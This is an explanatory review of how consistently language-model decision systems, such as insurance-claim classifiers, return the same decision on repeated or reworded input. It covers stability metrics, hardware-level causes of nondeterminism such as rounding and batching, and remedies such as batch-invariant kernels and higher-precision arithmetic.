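# Repeatability and robustness to rewording in language-model decision systems, and the effect of adding a symbolic solver

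## What a stable decision is and how stability is scored

A decision system is software that takes a description of a case and returns either one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as covered or not covered for an insurance claim, or a number, such as a tax bill. Many newer decision systems use a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Ordinary software usually returns the same result for the same input, but a system built on a language model may not, and it may also change its decision when the same facts are reworded.

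Suppose a travel policy pays for a cancelled trip when a relative of the policyholder falls ill. A policyholder writes that her sister came down with pneumonia on Monday, so she cancelled her flight to Lisbon. The insurer's system returns "covered". An hour later, a clerk submits the identical text and gets "not covered". The clerk then rewrites the letter, putting the flight before the sister's illness and adding a typo in "pneumonia", and gets "covered" again. The policy and the facts of the claim are the same in all three attempts. *ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) tests systems on insurance claims in both ways, by repeating the same text and by rewording it.

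### How text becomes a decision

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of one. To write, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts over. The temperature $T$ controls how randomly the pick falls. If $y_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

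Suppose a model has only two candidate tokens, one leading towards "covered" with a score of 2.0 and the other towards "not covered" with a score of 1.5. The probability of the higher-scoring token rises from 62% at a temperature of 1 to 99% at 0.1. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so at that setting software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

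Hosted models often give different outputs for the same input even under greedy decoding, which should make the output a fixed function of the input. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs at temperature zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Where users can choose greedy decoding, it seems to sacrifice little accuracy. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with random sampling at temperature 1 on seven benchmarks and found it more accurate on most of them, though the models tested are now two years old.

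A symbolic solver is a program, such as a theorem prover or an engine for the logic programming language Prolog, that derives a result from formal rules and facts by fixed steps. Given the rule that a cancellation is covered if a relative is sick, and the facts `relative(SISTER, HOLDER)` and `sick(SISTER)`, it will derive "covered" every time. It cannot interpret a letter written in ordinary language, so in a hybrid system a language model first translates the text into formal statements, which is called formalization, and the solver then derives the decision from them.

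Hybrid systems differ in how much the model has to translate for each case. Some use a fixed rule base, meaning rules that are formalized once, perhaps corrected by hand, and reused for every case. In Peer and Stabinger's system, for example, a large model translates a policy document of 20 to 50 pages into logic once, and experts can correct the result. A smaller model then does only fact extraction, which means reading each incoming claim and stating its facts in the vocabulary of the rule base. Under per-case formalization, the model writes both the rules and the facts anew for each case.

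When translating a letter that says "sister" in one sentence and "sibling" in the next, the model may create two formal symbols for one relation, and a rule that contains only one of them will not apply. This is called symbol drift, and researchers measure it with a separate symbol dispersion score. Hybrid systems also sometimes abstain, meaning they decline to answer, because, for instance, the generated program does not run or two attempts disagree. Stability scores depend on how the evaluator treats these abstentions. If an abstention counts as a third outcome, a change from "covered" to no answer is a changed decision. If the evaluator excludes abstentions, that change is not counted, and the system looks more stable than the policyholder would find it.

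### Same text, same meaning, new model

Repeat stability is how reliably a system gives the same decision when it receives identical input again. Perturbation stability is how reliably it gives the same decision when the input's wording, formatting or spelling changes but its meaning doesn't. Developers also care about whether decisions stay the same when they replace the underlying language model. Peer and Stabinger call these three properties intrinsic, extrinsic and LLM stability. Rabanser and colleagues, who study agents (systems in which a model carries out tasks with software tools), make the same distinction between repetition and rewording, but call the two properties consistency and robustness.

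Repeat stability does not guarantee perturbation stability. A program that looked up each letter's exact text in a stored table would repeat its decisions perfectly, but the lookup would fail if a single comma changed. Repeat instability also affects measurements of perturbation stability. If 5% of claims get a different decision when nothing has changed, then about 5% will get a different decision after a rewording that has no effect, so the effect of a rewording should be measured as the excess over that rate. Evaluators of compressed models have begun to report their results this way. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how small a decision model can get before its decisions change, describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that reports each effect of compression as the excess over changes caused by restarts and by how the server groups requests.

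Perturbation stability also depends on judging whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. If the rewritten letter puts the sister in hospital, or leaves out that she is a sister, a new decision may be the right one. Evaluators mostly have another language model write the variants, and that model can change the meaning by mistake. How much this matters depends on the data. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images. Of the 114 changed answers it traced, only ten came from rewrites that had altered or reversed the clinical question.

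Poor repeat stability makes the decision a person receives partly a matter of chance. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compare it to a Virginia judge who decided a child custody matter by tossing a coin, and whom the state's supreme court permanently removed from the bench. Poor perturbation stability is arguably worse, because it affects some people more than others. Peer and Stabinger point out that policyholders often write under stress and without legal training, make spelling errors and leave things out. A system that reacts to such things penalizes people for how they write. And when a supplier replaces the model, two neighbours with the same policy and the same mishap can get different answers before and after the change, even though no rule has changed.

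Suppose the engineer corrects one rule, reruns the test cases and finds that six decisions have changed. If the system changes about six decisions on every run anyway, she has learned nothing about her correction. Atil and colleagues add that conventional unit tests, which compare an output with one expected value, are much less useful when outputs vary between runs, and that instability compounds in a chain of components. If four classifiers in a row are each 95% stable, the chain's expected stability is 0.95⁴, or 81%, not counting ordinary errors.

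### Counting changed decisions

Let there be $n$ cases and $N$ runs, and let $d_{ij}$ be the decision on case $i$ in run $j$. The notation $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ stands for 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if not. The flip rate is the share of cases whose decision differs between two runs, or between two wordings, $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{d_{ia}\neq d_{ib}\}$$

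*Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a rate that compares decisions rather than the texts around them, because two outputs can closely resemble each other and still reach opposite conclusions.

With more than two runs, Atil and colleagues use the total agreement rate, the share of cases for which all $N$ runs give the same output:

$$\text{TAR@}N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{d_{i1}=d_{i2}=\dots=d_{iN}\}$$

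The agreement rate has two versions. TARr@N compares the raw text character by character, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as different. TARa@N compares the answers after a program has extracted them, so these two count as the same. TARr@N matters mostly to engineers whose next program has to parse the text. Only TARa@N matters to the policyholder, and it depends on the extraction program as well as the model.

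TARa@2 is one minus the flip rate for two runs. With more runs, the score can only stay the same or fall. If a system returns the rarer of two answers to a claim 5% of the time, two independent runs agree with a probability of about 90%, ten runs with about 60% and twenty with about 36%. A TARa@10 from one experiment is therefore not comparable with a TARa@5 from another, even though both are percentages.

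The same counts work for rewordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports the share of questions for which a set of paraphrases yields at least two distinct answers, which is one minus a total agreement rate across wordings. It also reports a mismatch rate, the share of questions where the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across the paraphrases. The mismatch rate is less strict, because a question doesn't count as a mismatch if two of three paraphrases produce the original answer, even though one policyholder in three has received a different one.

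A total agreement rate counts a claim that splits 19 to 1 the same as one that splits 10 to 10. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme distinguish the two by scoring each question with the share of its most frequent answer. If 14 calls out of 20 favour one party, stability on that question is 70%; with two possible answers, the lowest possible score is 50%. Another measure is how often two calls picked at random from the 20 would agree, which is 56% for a 14 to 6 split. Rabanser and colleagues rescale a similar quantity for tasks that end in success or failure. Their outcome consistency for a task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs. It is 1 if the runs always succeed or always fail and 0 if they split evenly. At 14 out of 20 it is 0.16, which shows more clearly than "70% stable" how close the system is to a coin toss.

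Some agreement comes about by chance. If a system approves nine claims in ten at random, two runs will agree on 82% of them. Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for agreement among several raters, corrects for this if one treats each run as a rater. Let $n_{ic}$ be the number of runs that give case $i$ the outcome $c$. The share of agreeing pairs of runs on that case is

$$P_i=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)$$

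and $\bar P$ is the average over all cases. Let $p_c$ be the share of outcome $c$ among all decisions. Then chance alone would produce agreement of $P_e=\sum_c p_c^2$, and

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. It has a known weakness when one outcome dominates. For example, if two runs both approve 98 of 100 claims and each rejects a different one of the remaining two, raw agreement is 98%, but chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is slightly below zero. This reflects the fact that the runs never reject the same claim, but few insurers would call the system random. Kappa is therefore best read alongside raw agreement.

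### Accuracy across runs, and what cancels

Much of the literature scores stability through accuracy, because evaluators compute accuracy anyway. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of run $j$ and $\bar A$ the mean over the runs, the standard deviation is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(A_j-\bar A)^2}$$

Song and colleagues report the standard deviation and the gap between the best and worst runs. Atil and colleagues report the gap but not the standard deviation, because accuracies across their runs were not normally distributed.

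For changes of layout, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define the performance spread. Given equivalent prompt formats $p_1,\dots,p_m$ and a set of cases $D$, the spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest:

$$\text{spread}=\max_i \text{acc}(p_i,D)-\min_i \text{acc}(p_i,D)$$

Nobody can try every format, so the measured spread is a lower bound on the true spread. Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference, dividing accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the original ones and capping the result at 1.

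Atil and colleagues' best and worst possible accuracy go back to the single case. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if run $j$ is right on case $i$ and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\text{BestAcc}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j c_{ij},\qquad \text{WorstAcc}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j c_{ij}$$

BestAcc is the share of cases that at least one run got right, and WorstAcc is the share that every run got right. Neither has to equal the accuracy of any single run.

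A ten-case example shows how far these measures can diverge. The correct decisions alternate between covered and not covered. Run A gets only cases 9 and 10 wrong, and run B gets only cases 1 and 2 wrong.

| Measure | Value for runs A and B |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% and 80% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 0 |
| Highest minus lowest accuracy | 0 points |
| Flip rate | 40% |
| TARa@2 | 60% |
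| Fleiss' kappa | 0.2 |
| WorstAcc | 60% |
| BestAcc | 100% |

Four out of ten policyholders would have received a different decision, yet the standard deviation of accuracy is zero. If run B had been the reworded version of run A, the spread would also be zero and the ratio of Rabanser and colleagues would be a perfect 1. None of these measures shows the changes, because the two losses on cases 1 and 2 cancel the two gains on cases 9 and 10. Four in ten is the highest flip rate possible at this accuracy. Two runs can disagree on a case only if at least one of them is wrong, so the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, here 20% plus 20%. A small standard deviation is therefore decent evidence of stability in a system that is right 99% of the time, but very weak evidence in one that is right 70% of the time. Peer and Stabinger express all three of their kinds of stability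 as standard deviations of accuracy, so their measures can also miss changed decisions that cancel out.

The amount of cancellation in the example is invented, but gains and losses in accuracy do commonly cancel. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with their compressed versions, which developers often treat as drop-in replacements. Across six compression schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They also explain why the gains and losses nearly balance. A model's first and second choices tend to be closer in probability when its answer is wrong, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and some of those wrong answers become correct.

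Their count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would have raised the count on the multiple-choice tasks by a further 20 to 40%. The omission is harmless for a covered-or-not decision, which has only one possible wrong answer. It would be serious for a tax bill, because a household could receive two different wrong amounts and the change would not be counted as a flip.

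A significance test can miss changes in individual decisions. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for spotting tasks on which an agent has become more or less reliable after a change. The test uses only the cases that changed and compares how many went each way, which suits an engineer who wants to know whether a new version is better. It doesn't measure how many customers will notice a change. In the ten cases, four decisions changed, but the test finds no effect because two went in each direction.

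### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures used to evaluate agents and code-writing models combine stability with correctness. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. It suits code generation, where a programmer can run tests on several candidates and keep one that passes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. Pass^k suits insurance claims better, because the policyholder gets one decision and has no test that would pick out the right one from several.

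If a system makes $m$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the unbiased estimates, which one then averages over tasks, are

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k},\qquad \text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

Each fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain only failures, or only successes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the estimator for pass@k, shows that the simpler formula $1-(1-c/m)^k$ gives values that are consistently too low. For pass^k, the simpler formula $(c/m)^k$ gives values that are too high. With four successes in five attempts, it gives 0.64 for pass^2, while the estimator gives 0.6. When $k$ equals the number of attempts, the two estimates become BestAcc and WorstAcc. *Claw-Eval* (2026) defines pass@k and pass^k this way, as the share of tasks passed at least once and the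 share passed on every trial.

If a system solves a task in 80% of independent trials, its pass@4 on that task is $1-0.2^4$, or 99.8%, and its pass^4 is $0.8^4$, or 41%. Both figures are accurate, so the same system can look reliable or unreliable depending on which one is reported.

The calculation holds for a single task with a constant success rate, but not for an average over tasks with different rates. If a system always solves four of five tasks and never solves the fifth, average success is again 80%, but pass@4 and pass^4 are both 80% too, because repetition changes nothing. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general form. If the success probability $p$ varies with a condition the trials share, pass^k is the average of $p^k$, which is never smaller than the $k$-th power of the average $p$. A large gap between these two values is a sign that the trials are not independent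 draws with one common success rate.

The τ-bench results contain such a gap. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, the model would have solved only 0.61⁸, or 2%, of them eight times in a row. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%. That is still a bad drop from 61%, but the gap between 2% and 25% shows that much of the unreliability was concentrated in particular tasks. This is useful to an insurer, which can have a person review the kinds of claim the model handles unreliably.

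### What zero observed flips can show

Sometimes a test finds no disagreement at all. How much that proves depends on the number of cases. If the true flip rate is $f$, the probability of seeing no flip in $n$ independent cases is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $f$ at which this probability has sunk to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 85 cases the bound is 3.5%. An insurer with 10,000 claims a year could see no flips in a test of 85 cases and still face up to 350 flips a year. To support a claim of fewer than one flip in a thousand, the test would need about 3,000 cases with no flips.

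Ten runs on each of 85 claims give 85 independent cases, not 850. Extra runs make it more likely that an unstable decision will show up, but they add no new claims, and neither do three paraphrases of one letter. Even for a single claim, twenty identical answers in a row are consistent with a chance of up to 14% that the next call gives a different one. That bound is too low if the runs agree because of some condition they share, as they may when they follow one another within minutes on the same server. The bound also applies only to claims like those tested, so results from short, tidy letters are weak evidence about long, muddled ones.

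Stability is how consistently a system decides the same case, whether or not the decision is correct. For example, a system that rejects every claim has a flip rate of zero, even though it wrongly rejects every claim that should have been paid.

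## The same question asked again at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a system given the same input twice should return the same decision. Many engineers also fix the seed, the number used to generate random draws, in case some randomness remains. In measurements first published in 2024, Atil and colleagues set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed, and asked each model every question ten times. They tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, and Mixtral-8x7B from the French company Mistral. The questions came from eight multiple-choice tests, including college mathematics, professional accounting, and a navigation test that asks whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point. No model gave ten identical sets of answers on any of the eight tests.

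### Ten runs of the same test

The size of the problem varied enormously between tests. The figures below are for prompts that included three or five solved examples.

| Model and test | Same answer in all ten runs (TARa@10) | Same text in all ten runs (TARr@10) | Right in at least one run (BestAcc) | Right in every run (WorstAcc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, navigation | 99.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
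| GPT-4o, professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% | 89.0% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 50.0% | 0% | 88.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 89.0% | 76.0% | 39.0% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, college mathematics | 22.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 4.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 7.0% | 0% | 75.0% | 3.0% |

On navigation, GPT-4o changed its answer to only one of 250 questions, although it worded more than half of its replies differently from run to run. On college mathematics, it gave at least two different answers to half of the 100 questions, and it did not repeat the same text in all ten runs for any of them. Across all models and tests, higher accuracy tended to go with higher agreement, but the link was loose. On college mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo was far more repeatable than GPT-4o but got far fewer questions right.

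In the last two columns, Mixtral's best and worst possible accuracy in mathematics are 72 points apart because it got 72% of the questions right in some runs and wrong in others. Atil and colleagues incorrectly describe this gap as the difference between its highest and lowest score. Mixtral's median run scored 31.5%, and accuracy on any one test varied by at most about 15 points between runs, so no run came near the best possible 75% or the worst possible 3%. The 72-point gap is the relevant figure for a person whose claim is one of those questions, but an engineer would be wrong to expect the system's overall accuracy to swing that much from one day to the next.

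Longer outputs were associated with lower agreement, both across all conditions and within each model. Length may not be the cause, since hard questions lead to long workings and might be unstable anyway. One comparison within a single test suggests that length does matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer in all ten runs on 46% of the mathematics questions without solved examples in the prompt and on 89% with them, while its median accuracy rose only from 32% to 38%. The examples probably led it to reply with little more than a letter, which would explain why the share of identical texts rose from 10% to 76%. But Llama-3-8B's agreement fell from 45% to 22% when examples were added, so the evidence is mixed.

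Atil and colleagues reached all five models through hosted services, which run models on the provider's machines and take requests over the internet. They then ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs, the processors most language models run on, without the usual speed optimizations, and its outputs were deterministic. Neither the model's weights nor the use of GPUs is therefore enough to cause the variation, and the most likely explanation is the way hosted services run the model. Consistent with this, a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained further on their own data was more stable than the standard one, and they guessed that this was because no other customers were using it.

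### How a rounding error changes a word

Most numbers inside a language model are floating-point numbers, which consist of a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. The processor rounds the result of each addition to the nearest number the format can represent, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Many operators run their models in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078.

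*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If the processor adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. That is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number BF16 can store, so adding 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding. If the processor adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. Both orders give the same result in FP32, a 32-bit format that stores 23 binary digits after the leading one, compared with seven in BF16.

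A model adds up thousands of products for nearly every number it computes, and traces of the rounding reach the scores from which it picks the next token. Usually this has no effect, because one token is well ahead. Let the leading token's score exceed the runner-up's by $\delta$, and let rounding shift the two scores by $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. Greedy decoding picks the other token only if

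$$\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1>\delta$$

so a flip needs a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues recorded one. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" stood at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, and that hundredth of a point settled the choice.

The figures also show that the disturbance was small. Between the two runs, the probabilities of "have" and the next three candidates all rose by a factor of about 1.06, as they would if only the score of "know" had changed. The ratios imply that this score fell by about 0.125. BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, so if the score was in that range, it moved by the smallest step the format allows.

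Once the two runs differ by a word, rounding matters little, because the model computes every later token from the whole text so far. The runs can then drift apart in content as well as phrasing. Longer outputs are more likely to diverge. If each token carried an independent 0.1% chance of a flip, a reply of ten tokens would come out identical 99% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. In practice, flips cluster where two tokens nearly tie. Yuan and colleagues found that such near-ties are common in reasoning models, which also write by far the longest outputs.

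They measured the consequences by running four models of seven or eight billion parameters under greedy decoding in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. One test was AIME'24, 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations in BF16. In FP16, another 16-bit format with finer steps, the standard deviation was 5.74 points, and in FP32 it was zero. In BF16, the length of the model's answers to a single problem also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

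The standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points. A steady average can hide many changes, as the ten-case example in the previous section showed. More than 90% of the BF16 outputs on MATH500 diverged somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Since accuracy moved so little, most of those divergences must have left the correctness of the final answer unchanged or offset one another.

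Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning, had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on AIME'24 in BF16. Part of the difference from the reasoning model again comes from output length, since Yuan and colleagues allowed the reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens and the others 2,048. They ran no large-scale experiments on models above 70 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

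### Other customers in the same batch

Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware and the batch size on purpose. The clerk changes nothing between her two calls, so something else must alter the order of the additions. A common explanation, which also appears in their paper, is that a GPU runs many threads in parallel and adds up their results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, rejects this explanation, arguing that practically none of the operations a language model uses to generate text depend on which thread finishes first. He had a GPU multiply the same two large matrices a thousand times, with many threads running in parallel, and got exactly the same result each time.

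His own explanation is the size of the batch. A provider processes requests from several customers together, in a batch, to use its GPUs efficiently. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, divide up their work according to how many requests are in the batch. With a large batch, a kernel can give each request's sum to one processor core, which adds all the terms in order. With a small batch, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines their partial sums. This groups the same terms differently, which changes the rounding.

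He demonstrates this with another multiplication. The first row of a matrix gives a different result when multiplied alone than when multiplied together with 2,047 other rows, although in exact arithmetic the other rows would not change the result. Each calculation gives the same result every time it is repeated.

A server can be deterministic and still look random to each of its customers. If someone could send exactly the same set of requests again with the same timing, every customer would get the same outputs. But each customer controls only their own request. They can't see or control how many other requests arrive alongside it, which depends on how busy the service is. Outputs would vary in the same way on other kinds of processor, because the cause is how kernels divide their work.

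This explanation also fits the observations of Atil and colleagues. A model run on their own GPUs, without the software that combines requests, always did its arithmetic in the same way. For closed commercial models, the explanation remains an inference. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme list other explanations that outsiders can't rule out. For example, a provider might send two identical calls to servers with slightly different hardware. Yuan and colleagues' results across twelve configurations suggest that this would be enough to change an output.

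### Making the arithmetic repeatable

If the problem comes from kernels that regroup their sums, the solution is to use kernels that always group them the same way, which Thinking Machines Lab calls batch-invariant. Three operations in a language model need such kernels because they add up long lists of numbers: normalization, matrix multiplication, and attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it.

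For normalization, the simplest solution is to compute each request's sum on one core, even when other cores are idle. For matrix multiplication, the engineer compiles one way of dividing the work and uses it for every batch size, which made He's version about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Attention is harder because the sum grows with the length of the text and is too slow to compute on one core. Ordinary kernels first set the number of pieces, then divide the text evenly, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece. With pieces of 256 tokens, the same text always becomes three full pieces and one of 232, regardless of what else the server is doing.

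He tested the kernels on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. Ordinary kernels produced 80 distinct texts, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times, so two texts picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so this first split changed only the wording, but the texts kept diverging afterwards. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

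The first batch-invariant kernels were slow. On a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones, and 42 seconds after Horace He improved the attention kernel. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for the open-source engine SGLang, compared with 61.5% for Horace He's improved demonstration.

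By 2026 the feature had become a setting in widely used software. In SGLang, an operator turns it on by adding one option when starting the server. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists the option as off by default. It also works at temperatures above zero if the caller supplies a seed, so random sampling can be repeated exactly. The vLLM engine has a similar setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* for release 0.17.0 listed only two recent series of NVIDIA data-centre chips as supported, while the vLLM documentation of June 2026 adds older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel.

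Switching the feature on does not guarantee that it works. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, a student seminar report, tested several small models on the first version of vLLM's feature and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines, though they did not try the model that vLLM's developers had used. On a personal blog, monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes one of vLLM's automatic tests, in which two outputs intermittently differed on one type of GPU even with the feature on. These are minor sources about young software, and later releases may well have fixed both problems. An insurer can easily check for itself by sending a few hundred old claims twice, once at a quiet hour and once under load.

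Yuan and colleagues instead propose making the rounding errors so small that they rarely change which token the model picks. Running the whole model in FP32 does this, but they estimate that it doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before they are used. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, but still does all its calculations in the slower 32-bit arithmetic. On MATH500, fewer than 3.4% of its outputs diverged between configurations.

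The two remedies protect against different changes. Batch-invariant kernels give exactly the same output however busy the server is, but He notes that the output may differ with another type of GPU or another software version. FP32 and LayerCast don't guarantee identical output even on one machine, because they shrink the rounding errors without fixing the order of the additions. They did, however, keep outputs nearly identical across two types of GPU. Batch-invariant kernels are therefore better for an insurer that runs its own server and never changes its hardware or software. Higher precision is more useful if the insurer expects to change hardware and wants old decisions to stay reproducible. The insurer can also use both.

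Whoever operates the server makes all of these decisions. A customer of a commercial service can set only the options that the provider exposes, and these vary by model. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme ran their tests, GPT-4o accepted both a temperature and a seed, but OpenAI had fixed the temperature of its reasoning model o1 at 1.0, a restriction that still applied to reasoning models in 2026. Setting the temperature to zero would not guarantee repeatable answers anyway. In tests by Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed and still gave two or more answers to half of the mathematics questions. Neither the temperature nor the seed affects the batch size.

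### Legal disputes and typed questions

Unlike mathematics questions, many decisions in law and insurance require a choice between two defensible views. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built a test of 500 such questions from American federal appeals that three judges had decided two to one. They had o1 summarize each case in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on the best arguments for each side, and told it to make both sides equally strong and to change the names. They then sent each question 20 times at temperature zero to Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, asking which party should win.

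Over 20 calls per question, Claude 3.5 named both parties at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, only one or two calls disagreed with the rest on many of these questions, so their answers were often far from evenly split. The test also makes instability more likely, because it uses cases that divided professional judges and summaries written to be balanced. When the two sides are closely matched, the model is more likely to give two tokens nearly equal probability at some point in its response. Routine claims should produce more stable answers, but people examine decisions on disputed claims most closely.

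A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In one case about commercial advertising, the law was allowed to restrict speech only as much as necessary, and the models found this condition met in some runs and not in others. An insurer that has a person read the written reasons for a decision would therefore not notice the problem, because each set of reasons is acceptable on its own. To find it, the insurer would have to ask the model the same question again.

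The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three changed their answers on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 11 or 12 expected if their instability were unrelated, so there is some overlap, but not much. A list of one model's unstable claims is therefore a poor guide to which claims will be unstable under its successor.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also put 50 of the questions to o1. It changed its answer on only 28% of them (±12 points), even though it was sampled at temperature 1.0. GPT-4o, at temperature zero, changed its answer on 43% of the full set. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that longer reasoning may lead to more consistent conclusions. Greater length gives the wording more chances to diverge, but it may also bring different lines of reasoning to the same conclusion. Fifty questions are too few to settle this, and all four of these models are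 now well out of date.

More recent evidence comes from decision models, a type of product that TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 with a model named Jev. A decision model reads a text and a question with fixed options, then returns a probability for each option without generating text, so small differences can't grow from one generated token to the next. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested the repeatability of five hosted decision models by sending each the same 50 items twice in October 2026, with caching turned off. Each item asked which of two responses to a request was better.

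| Decision model | Same decision in both calls | Average change in probability | Largest change | Exactly the same probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| DReX-Max | 100% | 0.007 | 0.089 | 62% |
| Mercury-Decide | 100% | 0.010 | 0.063 | 28% |
| Jev 1.14 | 100% | 0.014 | 0.070 | 36% |
| d1-ultra | 96% | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0% |

Three of d1-ultra's calls failed, so its 96% means that two of 47 decisions changed. Four of the five models returned slightly different probabilities on at least some items, as expected if their servers regroup sums, but the differences rarely changed the decision. Only pplx-decider returned identical probabilities throughout. Its provider may be using batch-invariant arithmetic, or both calls may have run under the same conditions by chance. Two calls per item aren't enough to tell which.

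With no flips in 50 items, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is still 5.8%, so the test can't show that the four models with perfect scores are more stable than d1-ultra. Subramanian also didn't repeat the calls to the text-writing models in his study. The results are consistent with shorter outputs making decisions more stable, but they don't measure how much an insurer would gain by switching.

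The small changes in probability matter when a system uses the probability for more than picking the likelier option. Suppose an insurer pays a claim automatically when the probability of "covered" is at least 0.90 and sends all other claims to staff. A claim could get 0.93 on the first call and 0.88 on the second, a change within the range that Subramanian measured for four of the five models. "Covered" is the likelier option both times, but the insurer would pay the claim automatically after the first call and send it to staff after the second.

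### A reworded letter

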